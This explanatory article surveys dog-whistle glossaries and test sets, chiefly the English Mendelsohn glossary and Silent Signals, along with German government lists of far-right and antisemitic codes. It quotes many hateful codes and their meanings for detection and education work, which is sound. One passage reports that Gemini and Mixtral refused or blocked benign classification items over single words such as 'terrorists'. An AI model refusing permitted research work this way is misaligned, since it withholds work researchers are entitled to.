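# Dog-whistle lexicons and evaluation sets outside English

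## What do dog-whistle lexicons and test sets record?

A dog whistle is an expression with an ordinary meaning for a broad audience and a second, hidden meaning for a narrower one. Politicians use dog whistles to appeal to one group of voters without alarming the rest, and people on social media use them to get hateful messages past moderators. A dog-whistle lexicon, or glossary, lists these terms and their meanings. An evaluation set contains texts with agreed labels, which researchers use to measure how well a person or a computer system recognises coded language. Most of this work concerns English, and much of it is based on a single glossary of 340 terms, nearly all from the United States.

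The phrase "dog whistle" started among pollsters. Jennifer Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, traces it to Richard Morin of the Washington Post, who wrote in 1988 of a "Dog Whistle Effect" in which small changes in the wording of a poll question changed the answers because respondents heard something that the researchers did not. That effect was unintended, and the phrase acquired its sense of deliberate manipulation over the following decades.

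### How one sentence reaches two audiences

In a 2019 speech, the US senator Josh Hawley attacked a "cosmopolitan elite" and called for an end to the "cosmopolitan experiment". "Cosmopolitan" literally means roughly "worldly", but to antisemites it covertly means "Jewish", drawing on an old accusation that Jews lack loyalty to the country they live in. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the English glossary, uses the speech to show how dog whistles work, following a model by the linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready. In this model, the speaker sends a message along with a persona, which is a signal of what sort of person is talking. The in-group picks up both and combines them to reach the covert meaning, while the out-group picks up only the message and takes it literally. Because Hawley never said "Jewish", he could fall back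 on the literal meaning if anyone objected.

A speaker who uses a term innocently will give the same denial as one who uses it as a dog whistle. Some scholars accept unintentional dog whistles, as Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) point out in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, while others make intent part of the definition. A lexicon can avoid this dispute by recording what a term can mean, but anyone who labels real sentences has to decide whether intent is required.

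### Two types, and a complication

Henderson and McCready distinguish two types of dog whistle. A Type I dog whistle only signals to the in-group who the speaker is, while a Type II dog whistle also changes what the message means. George W. Bush's use of "wonder-working power" in his 2003 State of the Union address is an example of Type I. Most people heard routine speechwriting, but fundamentalist Christians recognized a phrase for the power of Christ and heard a president who talked the way they did. "Cosmopolitan" is Type II, because a listener who decodes it hears a different claim, one about Jews.

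Even this example does not fit entirely into one type, because Saul gives another reading in which the listener substitutes "the power of Christ" into Bush's sentence and so receives a new message. That would move the example towards Type II. Some Christians in Saul's American audiences thought this reading was exactly right, while others thought it would make the sentence heretical.

Mendelsohn and colleagues divide the types further. Type I covers symbols, names that in-group members use for themselves, and references that only someone who knows the group's culture well would recognize. Type II covers coded names for concepts, such as policies or values, and coded labels for a target group. Some of these labels rely on a stereotype, as "cosmopolitan" does, and others are arbitrary. The distinction matters in practice because an outsider can reason from a stereotype. When the researchers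 asked GPT-3, an early large language model, for covert meanings, it got about 50% right for stereotype-based group labels and 26% for arbitrary ones.

Another group of cases fits the definition badly because the messages work only while the people they influence fail to notice them. Saul's main example is a 1988 campaign advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who committed violent crimes while on furlough. It showed Horton's face and never mentioned race. The political scientist Tali Mendelberg found that exposure to it made racially resentful voters more likely to favour George H. W. Bush, and that the link weakened once Jesse Jackson publicly called the advertisement racist. Saul thinks "inner city" (literally a district, covertly Black people) works similarly. Voters influenced by such a message could not tell a lexicographer what it means, because they have not consciously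 decoded it. The English glossary nonetheless lists both terms alongside codes that their users consciously understand.

### Slurs, euphemisms and disguised spellings

A slur insults a group openly, so the speaker cannot claim an innocent meaning. Henderson and McCready argue in *Signaling without Saying* that dog whistles therefore need a different model from slurs. They also reject the standard account of implicature, in which listeners work out an unstated message from the literal one, and treat dog whistles mainly as carriers of social meaning. The difference between hidden and open hostility also affects automatic moderation. Mendelsohn and colleagues filled the blank in 237 hateful sentence templates with a group's ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle. Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer, gave the dog-whistle versions markedly lower toxicity scores than the others.

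*Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2025) defines a euphemism as a substitute for a more offensive term that plays down its unpleasantness. A euphemism doesn't have to hide its meaning from anyone to do this, since everyone understands "passed away".

Disguised spellings hide a word from a filter or a casual reader. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, collected Chinese-language Google Maps reviews in which customers disguised their complaints. The title comes from a reviewer who wrote "newspaper eat" in English because the Chinese for "not tasty" (*bu hao chi*), said quickly, sounds like *bao chi*, "newspaper eat". An outsider can tell that this phrase needs decoding because it looks like nonsense, whereas a dog whistle such as "cosmopolitan" fits into a normal sentence.

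Dog whistles overlap with other coded language in at least three places. Some Chinese sound-alikes are themselves ordinary expressions, such as the word for "fried chicken" used in place of "super", so they also have an innocent reading. White supremacists on the forum 4chan replaced slurs with company names such as "Google" and "Skype" to beat moderation, which makes those names both filter evasion and dog whistles. The third overlap is with words that groups coin. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025), a study of language on the white-supremacist forum Stormfront and the misogynist forum Incels, treats coinages and dog whistles together as parts of a "cryptolect", a group's private vocabulary. The English glossary also includes "cuckservative", a far-right insult for mainstream conservatives, which has no ordinary meaning and so is not a dog whistle on a strict definition. Two lexicons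 of the same size may therefore contain quite different numbers of dog whistles under that definition.

### What a full entry holds

Mendelsohn and colleagues print one entry from their glossary in full, and it shows how much a good record contains besides the term.

| Field | Content of the entry |
|---|---|
| Term | "sex-based rights" |
| Covert meaning | Trans people threaten the rights of cis (non-trans) women |
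| Persona | Transphobic |
| Type | Concept: value |
| Register | Formal, as opposed to internet slang |
| Explanation | A critic's argument that the phrase is a wholesome-sounding, deniable slogan, like "family values" |
| Source | A blog post by David Allsopp |
| Example | A post accusing "so-called leftists" of siding with men's rights activists |
| Context | Tweet by the novelist J.K. Rowling, 28 June 2020 |

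Many people who use this phrase would reject the covert meaning given here. The source field shows that the interpretation comes from an opponent's blog post, which helps readers judge it but does not settle whether it is right. The glossary also records more than 1,000 surface forms for its 340 terms. These are the spellings, inflections and close variants under which a term appears in text, and a search without them would miss many uses.

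Kruk and colleagues searched Reddit comments and US Congressional records for the glossary's surface forms and got about 7 million matches, but at that stage they could not tell coded uses from innocent ones. The number 88 stands for "Heil Hitler" among neo-Nazis, because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, but on a sweatshirt it may just be a graduation year. That example comes from Oxford University Press' *Dogwhistles* (2024), which also shows why an entry needs to specify a country. In the United States "groomer" mostly smears LGBTQ people as a danger to children; in Britain "grooming gang" mostly targets Pakistani men. Some codes are hard to record in a word list. Austrian Nazis post pictures of egg dumplings, Hitler's favourite dish, on his birthday, and the picture means little without the date.

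Covert meanings also shift. The glossary defines "terrorist" as an Islamophobic dog whistle that implies Muslims in general are a threat, but Kruk and colleagues found Reddit users applying it to liberals. With a dated example, a later reader can at least see when the recorded meaning held. Examples also help language models. De Kock and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 to define words from the Incels forum. Experts judged 44.7% of its definitions correct when it had no context, and 90.3% when it had fuller instructions and ten posts containing the word.

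### Five tasks for a test set

In a 2024 test, Kruk and colleagues gave crowdworkers and language models 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. The tasks, from easiest to hardest, were to detect whether a sentence contained a dog whistle, identify the words that formed it, and explain what they meant. The workers, who chose terms and definitions from a short list of options, were right 67% of the time on detection, 49% on identification and 47% on meaning. The best model, a version of Google's Gemini that had seen a few worked examples, scored 87%, 76% and 74%.

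A model can score well on the first task and still misunderstand the dog whistle. "Did you see Kyle?" is a white-supremacist joke, because "see Kyle" sounds like the Nazi salute "Sieg Heil". When Mendelsohn and colleagues gave GPT-4 a message containing the phrase, it correctly suspected white supremacy but explained the phrase as a reference to an unrelated hand sign, an error that a yes-or-no test would have missed.

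The fourth task is disambiguation, deciding whether a known term has its covert or its literal meaning in a given text. Kruk and colleagues gave models a term, its covert meaning and a set of about ten sentences to sort. Sentences that refer to the covert meaning without endorsing it are hard to classify. In 2001, for example, the congresswoman Cynthia McKinney warned of unease among Muslims that a US "terrorist campaign" could become a war against Islam. She was referring to the covert meaning to object to it. The researchers counted it as an error when a model labelled such a sentence as coded, though a test set with a different rule would have counted the same answer as correct. These cases made up most of the errors that remained in a sample checked by hand.

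Discovery, the fifth task, means finding coded terms that are not yet on any list. All the other tasks can start from a lexicon, and they fail when the vocabulary changes. Sasse and colleagues imagine users shortening "cosmopolitan" to "cosmos". A system that has learned to distinguish the cocktail from the insult would miss the new form. In their benchmark, a system receives a large body of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles that occur in it, and has to find the rest. It gets credit for a term if it returns any of the term's listed surface forms.

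### Reading the scores

Precision is the share of a system's finds that are right, and recall is the share of what there was to find that it found. Take some invented numbers. A test set holds 1,000 posts, 20 of which use a dog whistle with its covert meaning. System A flags 30 posts and is right about 15, so its precision is 15/30, or 50%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. System B flags 10 posts and is right about 9, for a precision of 90% and a recall of 45%. (Plain accuracy is not much use here, since a system that never flagged anything would be right about 98% of the posts.)

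Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Both invented systems score 0.60, although half of A's flags are false alarms and B misses more than half of the coded posts. Sasse and colleagues prefer a variant, F0.5, that gives precision more weight, because a person has to check whatever the system returns. A scores 0.54 on F0.5, and B scores 0.75.

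Precision also depends on how common coded language is in the test. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that only 2 posts in 1,000 were coded. System A would still raise about 15 false alarms but find only 1.5 real cases on average, so its precision would fall from 50% to about 9%. Real test sets contain a higher share of coded language than ordinary text does. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 restaurant reviews and found coded language in 19 (0.35%). After they ran a targeted search for more examples, their finished dataset had 900 coded reviews out of 7,744 (nearly 12%). Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.92 in their tests, but I expect its precision would be much lower on ordinary reviews.

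 Those figures describe the enriched set; on ordinary reviews the precision would probably be much lower.

Recall is an imperfect measure of dog-whistle discovery because nobody has a complete list of dog whistles. Mendelsohn and colleagues report that GPT-3 surfaced 153 of the 340 terms in their own glossary, or 45%. If a model finds a genuine dog whistle that is missing from the glossary, the find doesn't raise recall and can lower precision.

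All of these scores are calculated as if the labels were correct. Inter-annotator agreement measures how consistently people label the same items when they work independently. Suppose two annotators read 100 posts (invented numbers again). Each marks 10 as coded, but only 5 of these are the same posts, and both mark 85 posts as harmless. They agree on 90% of posts, but much of that agreement could arise by chance because most posts are harmless. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement, 10%, with the disagreement expected by chance given how often the annotators use each label, here about 18%. Alpha is 1 − 10/18, or roughly 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two annotators, gives almost the same result.

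High agreement shows that the annotators applied the same rule, but not that the rule is right. Wan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.99, but the two annotators had written the paper and worked out the categories together. The labels also depend on who assigns them, because someone who uses a code, someone it targets and a local expert on the language and its politics may read the same post differently. An agreement figure may also cover only a small part of the data. De Kock and colleagues report kappas of 0.76 and 0.79 from a pilot on 50 words per forum, after which a single expert labelled each forum's full list of 3,050.

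## How were the main English resources built?

Most English work on dog whistles relies on the glossary that Mendelsohn and colleagues published in 2023 and on Silent Signals, a 2024 collection of passages that use dog whistles with their covert meanings. Kruk and colleagues built Silent Signals by searching for the glossary's terms, so any term missing from the glossary is also missing from their data.

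### From wiki pages to 340 entries

Mendelsohn and colleagues started with academic papers on coded political language. These tend to discuss the same few examples, so the researchers moved on to the press, where they found articles about phrases in recent campaign speeches and articles exposing code words from hateful online communities. They also came across several community-written wikis. RationalWiki was especially useful, with an "Alt-right glossary", a page on code words and a "TERF glossary". (TERF stands for "trans-exclusionary radical feminist", a label that critics use for feminists who do not accept trans women as women.)

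All of these sources describe codes that somebody had already exposed, so the list could not include codes from them that were still secret. The researchers were also outsiders to nearly all the groups concerned. Partly for these reasons, they asked GPT-3 to suggest terms, since its training text might have included text from places where they had not looked.

Each entry has labels for register, type and persona. A term's register is formal if it began offline or is likely to turn up in a mainstream politician's statement, and informal if it began online and politicians are unlikely to use it. There are 193 formal terms and 147 informal ones. The largest type is stereotype-based names for a target group, with 64 entries. The researchers took the persona from the explanation in the source and did not study who actually uses each term.

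Racist, transphobic, antisemitic and white-supremacist terms make up 270 of the glossary's 340 entries. Another 16 are Islamophobic, 6 are anti-Latino and 1 is misogynistic. These numbers partly reflect what the sources covered. For example, RationalWiki has a page on the vocabulary of trans-exclusionary feminists, which probably helps explain why the glossary has as many transphobic entries as antisemitic ones (73 each).

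The evidence behind individual entries also varies, as the public web version, the Allen Institute for AI's *Glossary of Dogwhistles*, shows. It lists "absent fathers" as racist code for the idea that Black men are irresponsible. The example comes from a 2015 radio interview in which Senator Rand Paul mentioned "the lack of fathers" and then said this was not just a racial matter. Whether readers take that remark as the usual denial or as sincere depends on whether they trust the source. Another entry, "abolish birthright citizenship", may not be covert at all. Its recorded meaning is that the United States should have fewer Latinos, but the writer quoted in the entry calls such talk "less dog whistle and more tuba" because the hostility is hardly hidden.

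Mendelsohn and colleagues invite the public to submit new terms through an online form. In December 2025, their website still gave the total as 340.

### What GPT-3 knew about the list

The researchers first tested whether GPT-3 could supply the covert meaning when given a term. Each of the 12 versions of the prompt included one of five published definitions of "dogwhistle" or none, with or without the word "secretly". Some terms had several forms, such as an emoji and a description of it, so there were 480 items and, with 12 prompts each, 5,760 answers. The lead author judged every answer.

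Mendelsohn and colleagues report that GPT-3 gave the covert meaning in 8.5% of answers when the prompt had neither a definition nor the word "secretly". This rose to 29.6% with "secretly" alone, 43.7% with a definition alone and 54.3% with both. GPT-3 gave the covert meaning at least once for 80.3% of the terms. Since the model and the terms stayed the same across prompts, a low score on one prompt is weak evidence of what the model can identify. Repeating this test in another language requires translating the prompt as well as the terms, and a clumsy translation could produce a low score by itself.

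For the second test, the researchers asked GPT-3 to list dog whistles. Of their 51 requests, 17 asked for dog whistles in general, 25 for ones aimed at a particular group and 9 for ones used by a particular in-group. A glossary term counted as found if it appeared in at least one list. GPT-3 found 153 terms by this generous rule. They covered 134 of the 193 formal terms (69.4%) but only 19 of the 147 online ones (12.9%). The only symbol it found was the triple parentheses that antisemites put around a name to mark the person as Jewish.

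The researchers also checked the 154 most frequent suggestions. Average precision was 66.8%, ranging from 91.3% for general requests to 50% for requests about transphobic terms. Many of the mistakes were openly stated stereotypes or conspiracy theories, which are hateful but not coded.

Results differed a good deal between personas. The table gives the five largest.

| Persona | Entries in glossary | Answers with the right covert meaning | Formal terms that GPT-3 produced |
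|---|---|---|---|
| Racist | 76 | 53% | 80% |
| Transphobic | 73 | 23% | 45% |
| Antisemitic | 73 | 46% | 72% |
| White supremacist | 48 | 45% | 83% |
| Islamophobic | 16 | 65% | 100% |

Some of these percentages are based on very few terms. The glossary has only about half a dozen formal white-supremacist entries, so the 83% in that row means GPT-3 missed one.

Mendelsohn and colleagues offer several explanations for GPT-3's weak results on transphobic dog whistles. Its training data may include less text from these communities, many of the terms are recent, and some are emojis that people put in screen names and profiles instead of posts. The researchers also suggest that GPT-3 may have memorized articles that call out particular terms. If so, the problem affects the whole test, because the glossary came from the same kind of article. Writers have discussed "inner city" for decades, for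 example, so a model trained on that commentary can explain the phrase even if it can't decode new ones.

### The Perspective test and the tool's retirement

Mendelsohn and colleagues tested Perspective API, a free toxicity scorer from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, on 7,665 sentences. They made the sentences by filling in templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate-speech detectors, with racist, antisemitic and transphobic vocabulary. Perspective API gave hateful sentences lower toxicity scores when they used dog whistles. This was true for all three kinds of hatred, and the scores for severe toxicity and attacks on identity were also lower.

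More surprisingly, slurs also scored lower on average than the ordinary names, especially antisemitic slurs. The researchers think Perspective may not have recognized these slurs as names for groups. The same explanation would cover the dog whistles, in which case the test mainly exposed gaps in Perspective's vocabulary. The templates were also abusive whatever word filled the gap. Most real dog whistles appear in language that sounds respectable, such as a politician's speech attacking a "cosmopolitan elite", so they would probably score even lower.

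Nobody will be able to repeat this test after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service. The cut-off for requesting access or larger quotas was February 2026, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool. The company attributes the decision to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

The 2023 dog-whistle scoring already could not be repeated exactly, because the version of Perspective it used was no longer available. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found that Jigsaw had retrained the model without version numbers or a public record of changes. Retraining could alter results considerably. When other researchers used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used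 set of prompts for testing language models, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve some evidence of how the scorer behaved, but researchers can't use these scores to rate new sentences. Perspective covered 18 languages. Researchers who want to try the same substitution test in one other than English will have to use a different scorer, and their results won't be directly comparable with the English ones.

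### From 7 million matches to 16,550 examples

A glossary gives one or two examples of each term, which is too few to train a system or study how usage changes, so Kruk and colleagues set out to collect thousands. They searched for the glossary's surface forms in 45 controversial Reddit forums and in speeches in Congress from January 1900 to September 2023. About 6 million of the roughly 7 million matches came from Reddit, and 327 of the 340 terms appeared at least once. They tagged each passage with only the first listed term the search found in it, so the data does not record a second dog whistle in the same passage.

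To reduce innocent matches, the researchers removed four common terms from the Congress data after finding no coded uses of them in an initial check. One was "Federal Reserve", the name of the US central bank, which is also used as a covert reference to Jews. They also took fewer examples of two very common words from Reddit.

To save money, they then sampled 100,000 passages and had GPT-4 sort them in batches, using the covert meanings in the glossary. GPT-4 sorted each batch three times, and the researchers kept only the passages it labeled as coded every time, since a doubtful case should get different answers on different runs. Some randomness seems to help, because precision fell by up to 10 points when the researchers reduced it.

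This left 16,550 examples of 298 terms, four-fifths of them from Reddit. The *Silent Signals* (2024) page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, lists 16,258 examples in the downloadable file, although the page's description still gives the higher figure. A study that uses the data should state which version it used.

Before running the full sort, Kruk and colleagues tried the method on 124 passages that two team members had labelled by hand, covering 13 terms with mostly nine or ten passages each. The two annotators worked separately and discarded the few items on which they disagreed, which also removed some of the hardest cases. GPT-4's precision on this small set was 95.7%. When the researchers later checked 400 examples from the finished dataset, precision was 85.3%. The drop is not surprising, given that the finished dataset covers 298 terms.

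If the 85.3% accuracy holds for the whole dataset, about 2,400 of the 16,550 examples are wrong by the glossary's definitions. Some of these are dog whistles with a different covert meaning from the recorded one, and counting them as correct raises accuracy to 89.4%.

There is no matching figure for how many dog whistles the method missed. The three-run rule favours precision, and the researchers acknowledge that it lowers recall. The roughly 83,000 passages that GPT-4 did not pass must include some real dog whistles, particularly subtle ones that got a different answer on one run. Silent Signals is therefore a collection of fairly clear cases, and a system that does well on it may still struggle with ambiguous ones.

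### Model scores from 2024

Kruk and colleagues also made the hand-labelled set of 100 sentences on which models outscored crowdworkers. Its 50 coded sentences all use single-word terms from the glossary, so the set leaves out longer phrases such as "law and order". Of the other 50, 25 use a listed term innocently and 25 contain no listed term. The table gives the accuracy of the four models they tested, with no worked examples in the prompt and with a few.

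| Model | Detect, no examples | Identify, no examples | Explain, no examples | Detect, with examples | Identify, with examples | Explain, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80% | 58% | 52% | 76% | 66% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 60% | 55% | 87% | 71% | 67% |
| Mixtral | 68% | 59% | 58% | 81% | 69% | 67% |
| Gemini | 81% | 70% | 67% | 87% | 76% | 74% |

All four models are now old, so these scores don't show what current systems can do. The ranking of the four is also uncertain. With 100 sentences, a score of 87% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the gap between Gemini and GPT-4 on any of the three tasks with examples could be due to chance. The drop in scores from detecting a dog whistle to explaining it is more reliable, since it appears for every model in both conditions.

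Results here also depended on the prompt. GPT-3.5 gave the right term and meaning 26% of the time when the researchers asked only whether a sentence contained a dog whistle, and 51% when they also asked it to identify the dog whistle. Gemini's safety filters blocked some answers and Mixtral declined others, often because of a single word such as "terrorists" in the passage. GPT-4 did best at disambiguation partly because it attempted the task, and another model's low score may reflect refusals more than misunderstanding.

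Another experiment suggests that GPT-4 was relying on memorized explanations. Kruk and colleagues asked it to define dog whistles from the glossary, first with no context and then with three to seven coded examples of each. It got 69.2% of the definitions fully right both times. On the Incels forum, by contrast, de Kock and colleagues found that giving Llama 3.3 ten posts and fuller instructions roughly doubled its success. A plausible reason is that GPT-4's training data already included explanations of the glossary's terms, while much of the forum's vocabulary had no published explanation. The comparison is tentative because the two experiments used different models and ways of judging the answers, but it gives a reason to expect lower scores in languages where less has been written about coded speech.

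In 2025 Sasse and colleagues used the Silent Signals passages as one of three collections for testing discovery, where methods based on word similarity scored below 6% on F0.5. In the 2026 version of their study, de Kock and colleagues tested eight models on six tasks. They found that general-purpose models could not consistently detect or decode extremist language, but that adapting them to the forums or writing specialized prompts helped significantly. Those results come from different data, so they do not show whether the 2024 scores have improved.

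### What later benchmarks take from the first list

Several tests that look separate rely on the glossary. Silent Signals takes both its search terms and its definitions from it. Sasse and colleagues use the glossary as the answer key for two of their collections and the 298 terms from Silent Signals for the third. They describe the third collection as an ideal case in which every post contains a dog whistle, but the manual check by Kruk and colleagues suggests that more than a tenth of the posts do not. Because these tests share much of their vocabulary, a model's success on all of them is weaker evidence than success on independent tests would be.

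Omissions in the glossary carry over to Silent Signals. The glossary has only one misogynistic entry, although the 45 Reddit forums that Kruk and colleagues searched include several for incels (men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships) and for men's-rights activists. The search therefore had almost no terms for finding coded misogyny, so the low counts in Silent Signals don't show that it was rare in those forums.

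The researchers give a similar warning about white supremacy in Congress. Their data contain very few examples, but the glossary also has very few formal white-supremacist terms to search for. Racist dog whistles are the most common type in both halves of Silent Signals and in the glossary. Comparing groups is therefore risky, but following one term over time is safer because the list stays the same.

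The glossary's focus on English and the United States carries over in the same way. The 45 forums include r/Portugueses and r/Russia, but a search based on an English list would have missed Portuguese or Russian dog whistles. A few entries come from outside the United States. One is #WomenWontWheesht, a hashtag from Scottish campaigners ("wheesht" is Scots for "be quiet"). The Allen Institute for AI glossary labels it transphobic and lists its covert meaning as trans people are silencing other women. There are too few such entries to test whether a system understands British politics, let alone politics in another language.

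Translating the list would not solve this. "Abolish birthright citizenship" refers to a right in the US constitution, and its anti-Latino meaning depends on American arguments about immigration from Latin America. In a country that has never granted citizenship by birth, the translated phrase would have nothing to refer to. The joke in "Did you see Kyle?" would also be lost, because it depends on how the English words sound. Other terms can be translated but may lose their covert meaning, and a translated list would omit codes that exist only in the other language.

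de Kock and colleagues built their lexicon from forum posts rather than starting from a glossary. They drew candidate words from two mainly English-language forums, based on who used each word and when, and then had experts judge them. This method can find vocabulary that no journalist or wiki editor has written about, but it requires a large archive of posts from a known extremist community and an expert who can read them. It also provides little information about the phrases that politicians use in public.

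## What do European lists of coded language contain?

In Germany, the federal intelligence agency, state interior ministries, prosecutors, a police awareness project and anti-racism groups all publish lists of coded language. They write mainly for people who have to respond to a symbol or phrase at work, such as teachers, police officers and court staff. Few of them write for researchers who want to search millions of posts, which is the main use of the English glossary. These lists can't represent all of Europe, because German law punishes public use of many Nazi symbols and several of the lists exist largely to explain that law.

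### The intelligence agency's brochure

Germany's federal domestic intelligence agency, the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz (BfV), published *Rechtsextremismus* (2022), a brochure on far-right symbols and banned organizations. It is for people outside the far-right scene who see a badge or T-shirt and can't tell whether it expresses far-right beliefs or is illegal.

In one 84-page edition, 56 pages cover the criminal code, 54 banned organizations, court rulings and Nazi insignia, and six cover clothing, number codes and memes. An appendix covers 12 kinds of sign, from the swastika to the Wolfsangel (a wolf-trap emblem that also appears in town coats of arms), with pictures, short explanations and the label "STRAFBAR!" ("punishable") where it applies. It includes none of the number codes.

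The codes the agency does explain are mostly old and well known. Besides 88, they include 18 for Adolf Hitler and 14 for a 14-word white-supremacist slogan from the United States. 28 stands for B and H, the initials of the banned group Blood & Honour, and replaced them after their use became a punishable offence. The far-right scene also prints "HKN KRZ" on clothing, but this is a disguised spelling of *Hakenkreuz* ("swastika") with the vowels removed, not a dog whistle.

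The legal test helps explain why codes get so little space. Broadly, a sign is punishable if an uninvolved observer would take it for the emblem of a banned organization. In 1998 a Bavarian court decided that the "life rune", which the Nazis had used, did not meet this test by itself, because it also appears in death notices, on gravestones and next to radio aerial sockets. A good dog whistle will rarely meet the test either, because outsiders notice nothing unusual. An agency that starts from the law therefore has most to say about signs that outsiders recognize.

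Two state-level brochures have the same emphasis. *Kennzeichen und Symbole der Rechtsextremisten* (2024), from the intelligence agency of Hesse (Landesamt für Verfassungsschutz Hessen), starts with the criminal code and has about two pages on codes. The brochure from the interior ministry of Rhineland-Palatinate (Ministerium des Innern und für Sport Rheinland-Pfalz) also has about two pages on them, after a chapter on the law.

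This may leave readers poorly prepared for what they will meet. Jochen Hollmann, who heads the intelligence agency in Saxony-Anhalt, thinks most followers of the far-right scene now avoid punishable symbols and use codes or catchwords instead. The state's interior ministry (Ministerium für Inneres und Sport Sachsen-Anhalt) quotes him in *Neuauflage der Handreichung „Kennzeichen des Rechtsextremismus“ veröffentlicht* (2026), a May press release announcing the fourth edition of the agency's handbook on far-right signs. The agency expanded the chapters on codes and slogans and added one on far-right media. Hollmann says the handbook is the most requested of the agency's handbooks.

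### How the reader's job changes the entry

Entries for the same sign can differ considerably, as those for the Odal rune do. *Aufgedeckt!* (2025), a German poster of far-right symbols, links the rune to the Nazi slogan "blood and soil" and names the Hitler Youth and two later groups, both now banned, that used it. A teacher who sees the rune on a pupil's jacket can learn what it means from the poster. The *Rechtsextremismus* entry concentrates on when the rune is punishable, which a police officer needs to know but a teacher probably doesn't. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 1998 that wearing the version used by one of the banned groups, the Wiking-Jugend, did not count as using a banned emblem, because it looked so much like an insignia of the German armed forces.

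Some lists have a much narrower purpose. In June 2026, Brandenburg's interior ministry published a leaflet about far-right codes on vehicle number plates (Ministerium des Innern und für Kommunales Brandenburg, 2026). It explains letter codes and the abbreviations of far-right organizations, which are short enough to fit on a plate. The German football association's website hosts a more general leaflet, Aktion Zivilcourage's *Rechtsextreme Symbole und ihre Bedeutung* (2013). Aktion Zivilcourage had the text legally checked and also issued it as a poster.

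The purpose of a list also affects how it treats intent. Prosecutors are interested in codes as evidence of why someone committed an offence. The Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Koblenz, a regional public prosecutor's office, lists common codes in an annex to its guide on antisemitic crime and says these codes can point to an antisemitic motive. It recommends the BfV's brochure on the far right for further practical help.

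In an educational brochure, the German anti-racism foundation Amadeu Antonio Stiftung (2021) compares antisemitic codes and metaphors to a dog whistle, but it thinks people can use them without knowing it, because some have been in circulation for centuries. An unintentional use would be poor evidence for a prosecutor looking for a motive, but a teacher can respond to it by explaining the history of the phrase.

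### Antisemitic codes and the dispute over them

Unlike far-right insignia, which usually belong to an organization, many antisemitic codes are ordinary words that people in several political camps use, so a list of them has to cover more kinds of speaker. In *LfV Sachsen klärt über antisemitische Codes und Chiffren auf* (2024), Saxony's intelligence agency, the Landesamt für Verfassungsschutz Sachsen, describes how people attach conspiracy stories and stereotypes to terms with few historical associations. The agency's leaflet, *Antisemitische Codes und Chiffren*, covers the far right, left-wing and Islamist extremism, and everyday speech.

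The BfV published a longer treatment in May 2026, an 80-page brochure called "Hidden Messages, Antisemitic Codes and Ciphers". According to The Jerusalem Post, it is for teachers, educators and interested citizens, and the agency says it is not a complete dictionary or a legal rulebook. The material is grouped by theme, and the themes include codes for a supposed Jewish financial elite, world-conspiracy myths, the medieval accusation that Jews murder children, attempts to present Germans as the real victims, and hostility to Israel. The agency also tells readers that a word or image does not always have a covert meaning.

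*Verfassungsschutz*, a hostile article by the commentator Riegel on the German website NachDenkSeiten, quotes several entries in full. The entry for "Wall Street" gives both the literal meaning, the financial district in New York, and the covert one, a "rootless" international Jewish finance. It explains that antisemites use the term to make capitalism look like a foreign and hostile power. "Globalists" supposedly have no ties to their own country, the same accusation behind "cosmopolitan" in Hawley's speech. The name of Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, can replace or supplement "Rothschild" or "Soros". These entries explain more than the HKN KRZ caption in the older brochure, but they lack the source and dated example that the English glossary gives for "sex-based rights".

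Riegel disputes the listed meanings. One entry describes *Ostküste* ("East Coast") as a reference to New York's supposedly Jewish-controlled financial centre and to Jews in general. Riegel takes the word to mean unrestrained banking power and suggests that the intelligence agency itself equates bankers with Jews. But he accepts that antisemites use some of the listed terms.

His reading doesn't support the entry, but it doesn't refute it either, since an out-group listener would understand a dog whistle in just this way. A set of real posts in which the context shows what the speaker meant would help, as would a survey of how listeners understand the word. Swedish researchers have done this kind of survey for terms in their own language.

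Ertel (2026), in *New German list of symbols conflates anti-genocide advocacy with antisemitism*, objects in particular to the inclusion of two images of Israel. One shows a bloody classroom with the claim that Israel kills 28 children a day. The BfV concedes that this image is much more open to interpretation, but argues that it reverses victim and perpetrator and that its red colour and text may revive the myth of the Jewish child murderer. The other is a cartoon in which an Israeli soldier unplugs a Palestinian baby's incubator. The BfV reads it as a claim that Jews stand outside all human morality. Ertel replies that the cartoon refers to a real event in November 2023, when Israeli strikes cut off the oxygen supply to a neonatal unit in Gaza, and that the brochure doesn't mention this.

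Most of the message in both images is an open accusation against Israel. The agency's case depends on their also covertly echoing an old myth, and it is harder to show that an in-group recognizes this echo than that neo-Nazis understand 88. The list also depends on how antisemitism is defined. According to Ertel, the BfV uses the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition and adds that attacks may also target Israel as a "Jewish collective". A narrower definition would probably exclude some of these images.

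There have been similar arguments about a booklet from the Buchenwald Memorial, at the site of the former concentration camp. TRT Balkan's *Are 'Ceasefire Now', 'Stop Genocide' slogans anti-Semitic?* (2025), a report from Turkish state media, criticises the booklet for placing a watermelon and a key alongside swastikas and SS runes. The watermelon stands for the Palestinian flag because it has the same colours.

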